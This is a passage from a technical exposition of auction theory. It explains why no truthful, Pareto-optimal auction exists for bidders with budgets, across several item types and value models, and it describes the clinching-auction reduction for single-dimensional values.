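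The impossibility for indivisible items with unrestricted additive values follows. A bidder who wants only A has values of 10 and 0, and a bidder who wants both has values of 10 and 10. An auction for all additive values must accept both reports, so bidder 1 can tell the same lie. The result for hidden interest sets is stronger, because it holds even if the auctioneer knows that each bidder values all the items he wants equally.

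### Identical items that are worth more together

Fiat and colleagues' proof requires items that differ, because bidder 1 lies about which ones he wants. *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions and the Adwords Polytope* (Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2012) describes the question this left open, whether an auction can be truthful and Pareto-optimal when the items are identical and a bidder's value depends only on how many he gets.

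Lavi and May (2011) studied complements, which are items worth more together than separately, in *A Note on the Incompatibility of Strategy-Proofness and Pareto-Optimality*. They proved that, for such items, no deterministic auction without positive transfers is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal, even with two bidders, two identical items and known budgets.

The bidders from the previous example show why. Bidder 1 has a budget of 4 and values each unit at 10, and bidder 2 has a budget of 5 and values each unit at 11. Each must again get one unit, with bidder 1 paying 3 and bidder 2 paying 2.

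With bidder 1's report fixed, the price bidder 2 pays for a given number of units can't depend on his own report, so one unit always costs him 2. Two units must cost him more than 5. If they cost 5 or less and he valued each unit at 11, he would gain at least 17 from buying both but only 9 from buying one, so he would report whatever got him both. Since he can't pay more than 5, he never gets both.

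Now suppose bidder 2 values one unit at 1 and two units at 1,000. He can't get two, and a single unit costs more than it is worth to him, so he gets nothing. Bidder 1 gets both units and pays at most 4, his whole budget.

Finally, leave bidder 2 as he is and suppose that bidder 1 values each unit at only 2.1. Pareto optimality requires that bidder 1 get nothing:

- If he had both units, bidder 2 could buy them for 4.5, and both would gain.
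- If he had one, bidder 2 would have paid at most 1 for the other, because that is all a single unit is worth to him. He would have at least 4 left and could buy the second unit for 3.

Bidder 1 therefore gains nothing if he bids honestly. If he instead claims a value of 10 per unit, he gets both units for at most 4. They are worth 4.2 to him, so he gains at least 0.2.

Lavi and May extend the impossibility to abstract social choice, where a rule picks one outcome from a list and collects payments. For example, the outcomes could be sites for a bridge, with each participant having a private value for each site. An auction of two identical units is a choice among three outcomes, because bidder 1 can get two units, one or none, and bidder 2 gets the rest. A rule that worked for all values of the outcomes would also work for the values in this auction, so no such rule exists. VCG works in all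 these settings when budgets are unlimited, a case that Lavi and May conclude "is really the exception".

Their theorem allows the outcomes used to test Pareto optimality to include payments to bidders. *The Incompatibility of Pareto Optimality and Dominant-Strategy Incentive Compatibility* (2013) excludes such payments, so rules such as giving bidder 1 everything for free count as Pareto optimal. The paper considers two bidders with public budgets who may have any value for each of two different items and for the pair. Some auctions that meet the requirements are dictatorial, meaning that the other bidder's report can't affect the dictator's utility. In a dictatorial spectrum auction, one telecoms company could choose its licences, and the government might collect nothing.

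The paper then adds a mild condition called nonarbitrary hoarding, under which a bidder may get all the items only if he values them more than the other bidder does or can afford to pay more for them. No auction meets this condition together with the other requirements. For some values, the requirements force the auction to sell each bidder one item at VCG prices. For others, they force it to give a bidder an item for free, whatever his rival reports. An auction that used both pricing rules would not be truthful, because a bidder could gain by misreporting his values to move from one rule to the other.

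### A second unit that is worth less than the first

Goel and colleagues found that no variation of the clinching auction with budgets can handle decreasing marginal values. This surprised them, because the case had looked more promising. Ausubel designed his original clinching auction for such values, and Goel and colleagues write that researchers generally believed a variation with budgets would handle them too.

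*On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* gives a direct proof for two identical units. The budgets are public, and bidder 2 misreports what a second unit is worth to him.

| | First unit | Second unit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Bidder 2, true values | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Bidder 2, reported values | 2 | 2 | 11 |

If bidder 2 reports a value of 2 for each unit, both bidders have constant values and the uniqueness theorem applies. Above a price of 1.5, bidder 1 can afford only one unit, so bidder 2 clinches the other for 1.5. Bidder 2 drops out at a price of 2, and bidder 1 buys the remaining unit for 2. Bidder 2 gains 0.5.

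If bidder 2 reports his true values of 2 and 1, bidder 1 must get both units. If bidder 1's value per unit were only slightly above 1, he would still get one unit, because he would value it more than bidder 2 values a second one, and he would pay no more than his value. The price of a single unit can't depend on his own report, so it is at most 1. With his real value of 5 per unit, bidder 1 would have at least 2 left after buying one unit. If bidder 2 held the other, bidder 1 could buy it from him for 2, leaving bidder 2 no worse off and gaining 3 himself, so the outcome would not be Pareto-optimal. The same is true if bidder 2 holds both units. Bidder 2 therefore gets nothing if he is honest but gains 0.5 by lying.

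Bidder 2's budget of 11 has no effect, because he would never want to spend that much. Only bidder 1's budget binds. Bidder 2 exaggerates his value for a second unit, which he doesn't get, and gains on the first.

The proof compares a bidder with decreasing values to one with constant values, so it applies to auctions that must accept both kinds of bidder. *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods* proves an impossibility for a broader class of preferences, under the added monotonicity condition that a bidder must win at least as many units if her demand rises and her rivals' demands fall.

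### Limits on which quantities the seller can supply

Goel and colleagues prove the impossibility for decreasing values without using the uniqueness theorem, and their proof applies to divisible goods. They start with bidders who each have a single private value per unit, and they restrict the combinations of quantities that the seller can supply.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the quantities that the two bidders get. The limits are

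2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6.

Suppose a seller has two machines, each with six hours available. A unit for bidder 1 takes two hours on the first machine and one on the second, and a unit for bidder 2 takes one hour on the first and two on the second. The seller can therefore supply three units to either bidder alone, or two units to each. Both bidders have a public budget of 1.

**Low values.** Without budgets, VCG gives each bidder two units unless one value is more than twice the other. In that case, the bidder with the higher value gets three units and the other gets none. Let bidder 1's value be v. When bidder 2 gets two units, bidder 1 gets two instead of three, so bidder 2 pays v. When bidder 2 gets a third unit, bidder 1 loses his remaining two, so bidder 2 pays another 2v. If both values are below 2/3, these payments always stay below a budget of 1. Goel and colleagues show that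 any auction meeting the requirements must then allocate as VCG does.

**One budget runs out.** Suppose v is above 1/3 and bidder 2's value is more than twice v, though not yet very high. VCG would charge bidder 2 a total of 3v, which is more than his budget. The auction must instead sell him as much of the third unit as he can afford at a price of 2v per unit. If v = 0.5, he pays 0.5 for two units and spends his remaining 0.5 on half a unit. He ends up with 2.5 units and bidder 1 with one. In general, bidder 1 gets 3 − 1/v.

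**The other budget runs out.** Truthfulness ties bidder 1's payment to the quantities he would get at lower reports. Let w be bidder 2's value. Just above v = w/2, bidder 1's quantity jumps to two units, and his payment for them is

w − ∫ (3 − 1/z) dz = 1 − w/2 + ln(3w/2), with the integral running from 1/3 to w/2.

This reaches 1, his whole budget, when w is about 1.238 and v is about 0.619. Bidder 1 has then spent everything, so he can't get more than two units by reporting a higher value.

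If w is even higher, bidder 1 gets no more at any report than he did before, so two units cost him at least as much as before, which was already his whole budget. His quantities therefore can't change. The same argument applies with the bidders swapped. Goel and colleagues conclude that whenever both values are above 0.619, each bidder must get exactly two units.

Suppose bidder 1's value is 0.64 and bidder 2's is 100. Both values are above 0.619, so each bidder gets two units. Because 0.64 is below 2/3, bidder 2 pays the VCG charge of 0.64 for his two units and has 0.36 left. Bidder 1 would give up 0.5625 units for that money, which would free enough capacity for bidder 2 to get another 0.28 units, worth about 28 to him. This contradicts Pareto optimality, so no auction meets all the requirements for these limits and budgets.

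To extend this result to decreasing marginal values, Goel and colleagues replace the limits with a value function. Suppose the seller has one divisible good, limited only by its supply. Bidder 1 values the good as if it were three units. Bidder 2 values his share as if it were the number of units that the old limits would have left for him. His first third of the good counts as two units and the other two thirds together count as only one more, so after the first third his marginal value falls to a quarter of what it was. An auction that handled decreasing marginal values could be used to run the auction with limits, and that auction is impossible. The impossibility holds even if the auctioneer knows the shape of each bidder's value function and has to learn only its scale.

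Goel and colleagues also identify a large family of limits, called polymatroids, for which a clinching auction does work.

### A claim that such an auction exists

Colini Baldeschi, Leonardi and Schäfer (2011), in *Multi-Unit Auction with Diminishing Marginal Valuations and Capacities*, claim that a variation of the clinching auction is truthful and Pareto optimal for advertisers with public budgets and private, decreasing values for keywords. Each keyword has the same number of advertising slots, and an advertiser can get at most one slot per keyword. When each keyword has only one slot, this is an ordinary auction of identical units, so the claim contradicts the theorems above.

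Their proofs show that the auction respects the budgets and capacities, leaves no profitable trade between bidders, and uses Ausubel's demand rule when nobody has a budget. They state that the auction is truthful without proving it, and then assume that every bid equals the bidder's true value. Their argument for Pareto optimality therefore applies only to reported values.

The direct proof's example shows that the auction isn't truthful. If bidder 2 reports his true values of 2 and 1, he demands only one unit above a price of 1, so bidder 1 clinches a unit for 1. Bidder 1 has 2 left in his budget and clinches the second unit for 2, so bidder 2 gets nothing. If bidder 2 reports 2 and 2 instead, he clinches a unit for 1.5 and gains 0.5.

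Colini Baldeschi and colleagues note that the journal version of Dobzinski and colleagues' paper also claims a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction for decreasing values, but gives no details. Colini Baldeschi and Leonardi also wrote the direct impossibility proof, with two others.

### Why whole items and divisible items need different proofs

Lies about interest sets and lies about second units work the same way. A bidder claims to want something he doesn't want, or overstates how much he wants it, so his rival has to spend more on it and has less money left for the next item. The proofs, like the argument for complements above, start from the clinching outcome for two whole units.

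That starting point is lost if the items are divisible. In Fiat and colleagues' example, bidder 2 ends up with one item and 3 left to spend. He values bidder 1's item at 11, and bidder 1 values it at 10. If he could buy a fraction, he would pay 3 for three tenths of it and gain 0.3, so the outcome wouldn't be Pareto optimal. The uniqueness theorem for divisible goods can't replace that starting point because it covers only anonymous auctions and equal budgets. The results on complements and decreasing values don't help either, because an additive bidder values the second half of an item exactly as much as the first.

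The theorem about supply limits is stated for a single good, but it also applies to additive values, because two divisible items can produce the same limits. Suppose item A counts as one unit for bidder 1 and two for bidder 2, while item B counts as two for bidder 1 and one for bidder 2. Either bidder gets three units if he has both items, and each gets two if bidder 1 has B and bidder 2 has A. Splitting the items gives every combination in between. An auction for all additive values would have to work for these two bidders, and by Goel and colleagues' theorem none does, even if the auctioneer knows how each bidder ranks the items. Dütting and colleagues prove the impossibility directly for divisible items when bidders have a separate private value for each item.

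## Different items with separate private values: the central impossibility proof

Dütting and colleagues prove the impossibility with only two bidders and two divisible items, using the values and budgets of the running example.

Bidder 1 values the items at 4 and 5 and has a budget of 5. Bidder 2 values them at 3 and 4 and has a budget of 8, which never binds. The budgets are public, and the values are private.

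The proof first shows that truthfulness, individual rationality and Pareto optimality together leave only one way to divide the items, in which bidder 1 spends the whole budget of 5 and gets item 1 and half of item 2. If the values change a little, the division is still unique, and a short formula gives it. The proof then shows that under this formula bidder 2 can get more of item 2 by claiming to value it less, which can't happen in a truthful auction.

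### A test for truthfulness that leaves out payments

Suppose a bidder who reports values v gets the bundle x and pays p. If he reports v′ instead, and the others don't change their reports, he gets x′ and pays p′. Here v(x) is what x is worth to a bidder with values v.

If his true values are v, he gains this much by claiming v′:

[v(x′) − p′] − [v(x) − p]

If his true values are v′, he gains this much by claiming v:

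[v′(x) − p] − [v′(x′) − p′]

In a truthful auction neither gain is positive, so their sum isn't positive either. The payments cancel in the sum, which leaves

v′(x′) − v′(x) ≥ v(x′) − v(x).

This condition is called weak monotonicity. If a bidder changes his report and his allocation moves from x to x′, the extra value he reports for x′ over x must be at least as large after the change as before. With additive values, the sum over items of the change in his reported value times the change in his share must be nonnegative. With a single item, a bidder who raises his reported value never gets less of the item.

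The test can rule out an allocation rule without considering payments. The *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"* (2006), by Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, applies it to a rule in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, which gives two bidders one object each to maximize the smaller of their two values. Bidder 1 values object a at 4 and object b at 10, while bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. The rule gives a to bidder 1, because the smaller value is then 2 instead of 1. If bidder 1 reports 0.5 and 2, the rule gives him b, even though his reported preference for b over a has shrunk from 6 to 1.5. He could lie this way when his true values are 4 and 10, or report 4 and 10 when his true values are 0.5 and 2. The gains from these two lies add up to 4.5 whatever the bidders pay, so at least one of the lies is profitable.

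This derivation works for public budgets because an auction that respects them never charges a bidder more than he has, whatever values he reports. His utility from any lie is therefore his value minus his payment. If budgets are private, a bidder who claims a larger one may be charged more than he can pay, and the formula for his gain no longer holds. Dütting and colleagues also point out that an auction could charge every bidder more than his budget. All reports would then be equally bad, so the auction would count as truthful however it allocated the items. Individual rationality rules out such auctions.

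Passing the test doesn't make an auction truthful. In *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (2006), Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues give an example with three outcomes and a bidder who has one of three possible types:

| | Value of outcome 1 | Value of outcome 2 | Value of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 |
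| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 |

A rule that gives each type the outcome with the same number passes the test for every pair of types. But outcome 2 must cost at least 55 more than outcome 1, or type 1 would claim to be type 2. Outcome 3 must cost at least 25 more than outcome 2, or type 2 would claim to be type 3. Outcome 3 therefore costs at least 80 more than outcome 1. Type 3 values outcome 3 at only 75, so it would rather claim to be type 1.

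The VCG auction also passes the test, although in the running example it charges bidder 1 a total of 7, which exceeds his budget. Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, proves that neither VCG nor any weighted version of it can both be truthful and respect budgets if at least one bidder has a finite public budget and bidders may have any values for the outcomes. The impossibility proof needs only that every truthful auction passes the test, so it doesn't matter that some untruthful ones pass too.

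### When bidder 2 values at least one item more

Dütting and colleagues work out what bidder 1 must get in the example by first considering lower values for him, where the answer is easier. These cases limit what he can get with his real values, because a bidder with lower values must not gain by claiming higher ones.

Suppose bidder 1 values the items at only 2 and 3. Bidder 2 values both more, so he must get both. If bidder 1 held any fraction of either, bidder 2 could buy it at a rate between their two values, and both would gain. Bidder 2 could afford this because he has paid at most what his items are worth to him, and his budget of 8 exceeds his total value of 7 for both items.

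Bidder 1 gets nothing here, so by individual rationality he pays nothing. He doesn't receive money either. If bidder 1 valued both items at zero, bidder 2 would get everything however little he bid, so bidder 2 would pay nothing, as in the proof about hidden interest sets, and the seller would have no money to give bidder 1. If the auction paid bidder 1 for losing with some other report, such as 2 and 3, a bidder 1 with values of zero would submit that report and collect the money. So bidder 1's utility is zero whenever bidder 2 values both items more.

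Now suppose that bidder 1 values item 1 at 4 and item 2 at 3.9. He values item 1 more than bidder 2 does, and item 2 less. He must get all of item 1 and none of item 2, because otherwise one bidder could profitably buy from the other. Bidder 1 could afford to buy item 1, since his budget of 5 exceeds his value of 4 for all of it.

He must also pay exactly 3 for it:

- If he paid more, say 3.4, he could report a value of 3.2 for item 1. He would still get it, and individual rationality would cap his payment at 3.2.
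- If he paid less, say 2.6, then a bidder 1 who valued item 1 at only 2.8 would claim to value it at 4. He would gain 0.2, while an honest report would leave him with nothing.

Bidder 1's critical value for item 1, the lowest report at which he wins it, is thus 3, which is bidder 2's value. Bidder 1 pays 3, as in Vickrey's auction, and gains 1. His budget hasn't mattered so far.

### When bidder 1 values both items more but can't afford both

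Bidder 1's real values, 4 and 5, are both higher than bidder 2's. As the first section showed, he must then hold all of both items if he has any money left. If he has spent his whole budget of 5, he must hold all of item 1 and at least a fifth of item 2.

But he can't hold both items in full. His payment would be at most 5, so if he valued item 2 at 3.9 instead, he could claim to value it at 5 and get items worth 7.9 to him for at most 5. He would gain at least 2.9, compared with only 1 if he reported his true value.

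So bidder 1 pays exactly 5 and gets all of item 1 and a share s < 1 of item 2. Three comparisons determine s.

**s is at most 1/2.** The bidder who values item 2 at 3.9 gains 1 by being honest. If he claims 5, he gains 4 + 3.9s − 5. This can't be more than 1 in a truthful auction, so s is at most 2/3.9, or about 0.513. The same argument for any value v below 4 shows that s is at most 2/v. This bound approaches 1/2 as v approaches 4, so s can't be more than 1/2.

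Bidder 1 actually values item 2 at 5. If he claimed to value it at 3.9, he would get item 1 alone for 3 and gain 1. Because the auction is truthful, his gain from reporting his real value, 4 + 5s − 5, must be at least 1, so s is at least 0.4.

**Bidder 1's share of item 2 is at least a half.** Suppose bidder 1 instead valued item 2 at 4.01. He would still value both items more than bidder 2 does, so he would still pay 5 and get all of item 1. By the comparison in the previous step, his share of item 2 would be at least 2/4.01, or about 0.499. The real bidder 1 could report a value of 4.01, and he would pay 5 and get all of item 1 with either report. If his honest report gave him a smaller share of item 2, he would gain by lying, which a truthful auction rules out. His honest share is therefore also at least 2/4.01. Repeating the argument with values closer to 4 brings this lower bound as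 close to 1/2 as we like, so his share is at least 1/2.

So s is exactly 1/2. Write v21 and v22 for bidder 2's values for items 1 and 2, and b1 for bidder 1's budget. The same steps give, for any values of this kind,

bidder 1's share of item 2 = (b1 − v21) ÷ v22.

In effect, bidder 1 buys at bidder 2's values. He pays 3 for item 1 and spends the remaining 2 on item 2 at a rate of 4 per unit. His own values don't appear in the formula and determine only which case applies.

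The argument so far excludes all but one of the Pareto-optimal divisions listed for the example in the first section. It doesn't determine what bidder 2 pays for the other half of item 2, but the rest of the proof doesn't use that payment.

### The lie that raises one value and lowers the other

Bidder 1 has no reason to lie under this division, since he can't influence the rates at which he buys. But bidder 2's report sets those rates.

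Let bidder 2 report 3.1 and 3.95 instead of 3 and 4. The formula still applies, because all of its conditions still hold:

| Condition | Bidder 2 reports 3 and 4 | Bidder 2 reports 3.1 and 3.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 values item 1 more | 4 > 3 | 4 > 3.1 |
| Bidder 1 values item 2 more | 5 > 4 | 5 > 3.95 |
| Bidder 1's budget is more than his value for item 1 | 5 > 4 | 5 > 4 |
| Relative to item 2, bidder 1 values item 1 more than bidder 2 does | 4 × 4 > 5 × 3 | 4 × 3.95 > 5 × 3.1 |
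| Bidder 1 can't afford both items at bidder 2's values | 7 > 5 | 7.05 > 5 |
| Bidder 2's budget is more than his value for both items | 8 > 7 | 8 > 7.05 |

The fourth condition holds by the smallest margin, 15.8 against 15.5. It ensures that bidder 1 gets all of item 1 before any of item 2.

Bidder 1's share of item 2 falls from 0.5 to 1.9/3.95, or about 0.481. Bidder 2's share rises from 0.5 to about 0.519, although he reports a lower value for the item. He gets none of item 1 both times, so his higher report for that item doesn't count in the weak monotonicity test. The total in the test is −0.05 × 0.019, which is negative, so the auction violates weak monotonicity and can't be truthful. Since no other auction was possible, this proves the theorem.

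The lie makes item 1 cost bidder 1 0.1 more. At the new rate of 3.95, the half of item 2 that he was buying would cost him 0.025 less. He is therefore 0.075 short and has to give up 0.019 of item 2.

Either half of the lie on its own would pass the test:

| Bidder 2 reports | Bidder 1's share of item 2 | Bidder 2's share of item 2 | Compared with a report of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | |
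| 3.1 and 4 | 0.475 | 0.525 | passes, with a total of exactly zero |
| 3 and 3.95 | 0.506 | 0.494 | passes |
| 3.1 and 3.95 | 0.481 | 0.519 | fails |

Raising only the report for item 1 gets bidder 2 more of item 2, but his reported value for item 2 hasn't changed, so this passes the test. Lowering only the report for item 2 gets him less of it, which also passes. The proof therefore needs him to overstate his value for item 1 and understate his value for item 2 at the same time. Dütting and colleagues note that in all earlier impossibility proofs in this area, bidders either only overstated or only understated their values.

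For the general proof, let bidder 2 raise his report for item 1 by a small amount α and lower his report for item 2 by a smaller amount β. Weak monotonicity requires that bidder 2's share of item 2 not rise, so bidder 1's must not fall:

(b1 − v21 − α) ÷ (v22 − β) ≥ (b1 − v21) ÷ v22.

Rearranging gives

b1 ≥ v21 + (α/β) × v22.

Since α is larger than β, the right-hand side is more than v21 + v22. But bidder 1 can't afford both items at bidder 2's values, so b1 is less than v21 + v22, which contradicts the inequality. In the example, the inequality would require 5 to be at least 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

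The combined gains from lying can be much larger than in the example, where the two possible lies, from 3 and 4 to 3.1 and 3.95 or the reverse, have gains that add up to less than 0.001. Dütting and colleagues choose small changes only so that the conditions still hold, and some much larger changes satisfy them too. Under the formula, bidder 2 gets about 6% of item 2 if he values the items at 0.5 and 4.8, and 44% if he values them at 2.9 and 3.75. The gains from the two lies between these types add up to 1.05 × 0.3775, or about 0.40, so whatever the auction charges, one of the two types gains at least 0.19 by pretending to be the other.

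### The same contradiction in prices

The conflict also shows in the prices bidder 2 would face. Mu'alem adapts a standard result on auctions without budgets to bidders who have them. In a truthful auction, the other bidders' reports set one price for each outcome a bidder can get, and he gets the affordable outcome he likes best at those prices. If his own report could change the price of an outcome, he would make whichever report led to the lower price.

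When bidder 1's report is fixed at 4 and 5, bidder 2 faces one list of prices, which includes a price for every share of item 2 that he might get without any of item 1.

Types of bidder 2 who value item 2 at 4 get different shares of it depending on their value for item 1. A type who values item 1 at 1.4 gets a tenth of item 2, because bidder 1 has 3.6 left and buys nine tenths. A type who values item 1 at 3 gets half. Neither gets any of item 1, so they have the same preferences over what the auction offers them. If one share were a better deal than the other, the type getting the worse deal would claim to be the other type. Both types must therefore be equally happy with either share, so moving from a tenth to a half must cost 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The same holds for any two shares in between, so the price must rise at a rate of 4 from a tenth to a half.

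Now take the types who value item 2 at 3.95. Those who value item 1 at 1.445 get a tenth of item 2, and those who value item 1 at 3.025 get half of item 2. By the same reasoning, the price must rise at a rate of 3.95 per unit of item 2, so moving from a tenth to a half must cost 1.58.

But it's the same price list, so the same step can't cost both 1.6 and 1.58. The auctioneer can't solve this by showing different lists to different types, because the only way to learn bidder 2's type is to ask him.

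The impossibility arises because Pareto optimality and bidder 1's incentives make bidder 2's share of item 2 depend on his value for item 1, even though he gets none of item 1. Bidder 2 has no reason to report that value honestly unless the prices leave him indifferent between the shares of item 2 that different reports would give him, and no list of prices can do this for all of his types at once.

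### Why a single item escapes

The clinching auction meets every requirement when there is one divisible item and budgets are public, as Bhattacharya and colleagues also note. Comparing it with the forced division shows what the second item changes.

Suppose that only item 2 is for sale. Bidder 1 values it at 5 and has a budget of 2, which is what he has left in the example after paying 3 for item 1. Bidder 2 has plenty of money and values the item at v, between 2 and 5. As in the earlier example with one limited and one unlimited bidder, bidder 2 clinches until the price reaches v. He gets a share of 1 − 2/v and pays 2 ln(v/2) in total, and bidder 1 spends his 2 on the rest.

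If v is 4, each bidder gets half, as in the two-item problem. But here each share of the item goes to only one type of bidder 2. The type with v = 4 gets half, and the type with v = 3.95 gets 0.494. The price list can therefore rise, at every share, at a rate equal to the value of the one type who stops there, which is 4 at a half and 3.95 at 0.494. With two items, types who value item 2 at 4 and types who value it at 3.95 can both end up with half of it, so the price list would have to rise at two rates at the same point.

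The single-item auction also relies on bidder 1's budget of 2 being public. In the two-item problem, bidder 1's total budget of 5 is public, but the money left for item 2 is 5 minus bidder 2's reported value for item 1, and bidder 2 can lie about that value.

Suppose the seller auctions the items one after the other, each in a clinching auction. If both bidders bid honestly, bidder 1 wins item 1 for 3, which leaves him 2, and then each bidder gets half of item 2. The requirements force this division. Bidder 2 pays 2 ln 2, about 1.39, for a half that is worth 2 to him, and gains about 0.61. If he instead lies by staying in the first auction until the price reaches 3.1, bidder 1 has only 1.9 left for the second. Bidder 2 then gets 0.525 of item 2 for about 1.41 and gains about 0.69, without lying about item 2. Different prices for item 2 could remove the gain from this lie, but the argument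 about rates shows that no prices remove the gain from every such lie.

Earlier proofs also rely on a bidder who makes a rival spend more on one item, leaving the rival less for another. When the items are identical and the budgets public, bidder 2 has only one number to report. If he raises it to make bidder 1 pay more for the first units, he also commits to buying more units at higher prices. When he has a separate value for each item, he can bid up the item he isn't going to get and shade his bid for the one he wants.

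### What the proof uses and what it leaves open

The impossibility holds even when only one of the two bidders has a binding budget and the other has more money than he could ever want to spend.

As with identical units, the theorem extends to more bidders by adding some who value nothing. It extends to more items by adding some that are worthless to everyone.

All the conditions in the table are strict inequalities, so they still hold if any of the numbers changes slightly. The contradiction therefore doesn't depend on a tie or other rare coincidence. For any two different positive budgets, not just 5 and 8, there are values that satisfy the conditions. If the budgets are 5 and 5.1, for example, bidder 1 could value the items at 4 and 2.5, and bidder 2 could value them at 3 and 2.05. The proof doesn't work if the budgets are equal, because bidder 2's total value has to be more than bidder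 1's budget and less than bidder 2's. Goel and colleagues' theorem about supply limits covers this case, since both of its bidders have a budget of 1 and the supply limits can arise from two divisible items.

The proof doesn't assume the strong form of no positive transfers, so it rules out even auctions that move money from one bidder to another, as long as the seller doesn't pay out money overall. It also covers private budgets.

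This argument requires divisible items, because the forced outcome gives bidder 1 half of an item. For whole items, the impossibility result comes from Fiat and colleagues' example of hidden interest sets. Dütting and colleagues extend their theorem to lotteries by treating a share of an item as a chance of winning it.

The proof relies on bidder 2 being able to raise his value for one item and lower his value for the other. He can't do that if all bidders agree on how much better one item is than another and each has only one private number. Dütting and colleagues suggest looking for other restrictions on values that would have the same effect. The theorem shows that some outcomes of a truthful auction must leave a profitable trade undone, but it doesn't bound the size of that trade, which may be small.

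The journal version, Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger (2015), *Auctions for heterogeneous items and budget limits*, keeps the theorem. Starnberger (2015) also includes it in his dissertation, *Combinatorial Auctions with Bidding Constraints and Network Externalities*, with a table of what was then known about auctions with budgets. For every kind of value in the table, with public or private budgets and with divisible or whole items, researchers had either found a deterministic auction or proved that none exists. The only open cases in the table concern randomised auctions.

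## Items that all bidders rank alike: divisible and indivisible cases

A bidder can't raise his value for one item and lower his value for another if everyone agrees on how much better one item is than the other. Dütting and colleagues study this case by giving each item a publicly known quality and each bidder a single private number, his value per unit of quality:

value of an item to a bidder = his value per unit of quality × the item's quality.

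Such values are single-dimensional. They suit advertising slots on a page of search results, where a slot's quality is the number of clicks it tends to attract. If one slot brings 2 clicks a minute and another brings 1, an advertiser who earns 1.2 from a click values the slots at 2.4 and 1.2. He can exaggerate or understate the two values only together, because the better slot is always worth twice as much as the other. Starnberger also gives the examples of display advertisements of different sizes, if advertisers have a value per pixel, and bulk packages of impressions, if they have a value per impression.

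Bidders with single-dimensional values also agree on how much one item is worth relative to another, so the swaps that the central proof relies on can't help them. If the better of two slots is worth twice as much as the worse one, trading half of the better slot for all of the worse one leaves both bidders with items of the same value as before. Each bidder cares only about the total quality he holds, so the different items amount to a single good that comes in units of different sizes.

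### Divisible items: one auction for everything

If the items are divisible, the lumps don't matter. For public budgets, Dütting and colleagues give a deterministic auction that meets every requirement. It runs the clinching auction once, for an imaginary item that stands for the whole collection:

1. Add up the qualities and multiply each bidder's value by the total. This is his value for the imaginary item.
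2. Run the clinching auction for one divisible item with these values and the bidders' real budgets.
3. Give each bidder the same share of every real item as he won of the imaginary one, and charge him the same payment.

Suppose three advertisers compete for the two slots, whose total quality is 3.

| | Value per unit of quality | Value of both slots | Budget | Share of each slot | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
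| Bidder 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1/3 | 1.22 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4/9 | 2 |
| Bidder 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 |

Bidders 2 and 3 have a combined budget of 3, so nobody clinches anything until the price of the imaginary item reaches 3. At a higher price p, they can afford only 3/p of the item, and bidder 1 clinches the rest. Bidder 1 quits when the price reaches 4.5, having clinched a third of the item for a total of 3 ln 1.5, about 1.22. Bidders 2 and 3 then spend their whole budgets on the remaining two thirds at a price of 4.5.

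Whatever a bidder reports, his utility is the same as in the clinching auction of the imaginary item. That auction is truthful, so the auction of real slots is too. The payments are also the same, so no bidder exceeds his budget, ends with negative utility or receives money.

Pareto optimality needs a separate argument, because several real items allow trades that one item doesn't. The outcome for the imaginary item passes the no-trade test for one divisible good, and equal shares preserve this. In the example, both slots are fully sold, and only bidder 1, who has the lowest value, has money left. The proof of that test still works when total quality replaces quantity, because a swap matters to a bidder only if it changes his total quality.

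A bidder's shares of the different items need not be equal. In the example, the three bidders hold 1, 4/3 and 2/3 units of quality. The seller could instead give bidder 1 the whole of the worse slot and divide the better one two to one between bidders 2 and 3. Every bidder would be just as well off as before, and the outcome would still be Pareto optimal.

Bhattacharya and colleagues described the clinching auction for any number of bidders as a continuous-time process. Dütting and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, which they believe is the first to run in polynomial time for arbitrarily many bidders. It jumps between the prices at which a bidder starts clinching or quits. For example, if bidder 1 had a higher value, the next such price would be 3e^(2/3), about 5.84, because he would then have 2 left and bidder 2 would start clinching alongside him. Each bidder starts at most once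 and quits at most once, so the number of jumps grows only in proportion to the number of bidders. A version of the reduction that uses lotteries also handles private budgets.

### Whole items: the published impossibility

A seller who can't split the slots can't use equal shares, and selling both slots as one package isn't always Pareto-optimal. Suppose bidder 1 has a value of 1.2 per unit of quality and a budget of 2.5, while bidder 2 has a value of 1 and a large budget. Bidder 1 can offer at most 2.5 for the package, which bidder 2 values at 3, so bidder 2 wins. Bidder 1 could then buy the better slot from bidder 2 for 2.2, and both would gain.

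According to the third theorem of Dütting and colleagues, no deterministic auction for whole items with single-dimensional values is both truthful and Pareto-optimal, even if budgets are public. This would contrast with the case of identical whole units, where the clinching auction has both properties. The proof uses two general results about single-dimensional values.

The first is a version of the no-trade test that allows trades of items and money together. An outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when every item has an owner and no reallocation both raises the total value and lets the bidders who gain quality compensate those who lose it. Each bidder who gains quality can pay at most the money he has left or what the extra quality is worth to him, whichever is less.

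The second result says that an auction with public budgets is truthful exactly when a higher report never gets a bidder less total quality and his payments follow a formula:

payment = payment at a report of zero + the sum, over each increase in quality, of the increase × its critical value.

The critical value for an increase in a bidder's allocation is the lowest report at which he gets it. Suppose a bidder wins nothing if he reports less than 0.8, the worse slot from 0.8, and both slots from 1.1. If he pays nothing at a report of zero, truthfulness requires the worse slot to cost 0.8 and both slots to cost 0.8 + 2 × 1.1 = 3, since the better slot is worth twice his value. If both cost 3.2, a bidder with a value of 1.15 would gain 0.25 by reporting truthfully and 0.35 by reporting 1. If both cost 2.8, a bidder with a value of 1.05 would gain 0.25 by reporting truthfully and 0.35 by reporting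 1.1.

The proof has two bidders and two slots. It requires that bidder 1's value be higher than bidder 2's and that bidder 1 could afford the better slot at bidder 2's value. The example meets both conditions, since 1.2 is more than 1 and 2.5 is more than 2. The proof then runs as follows:

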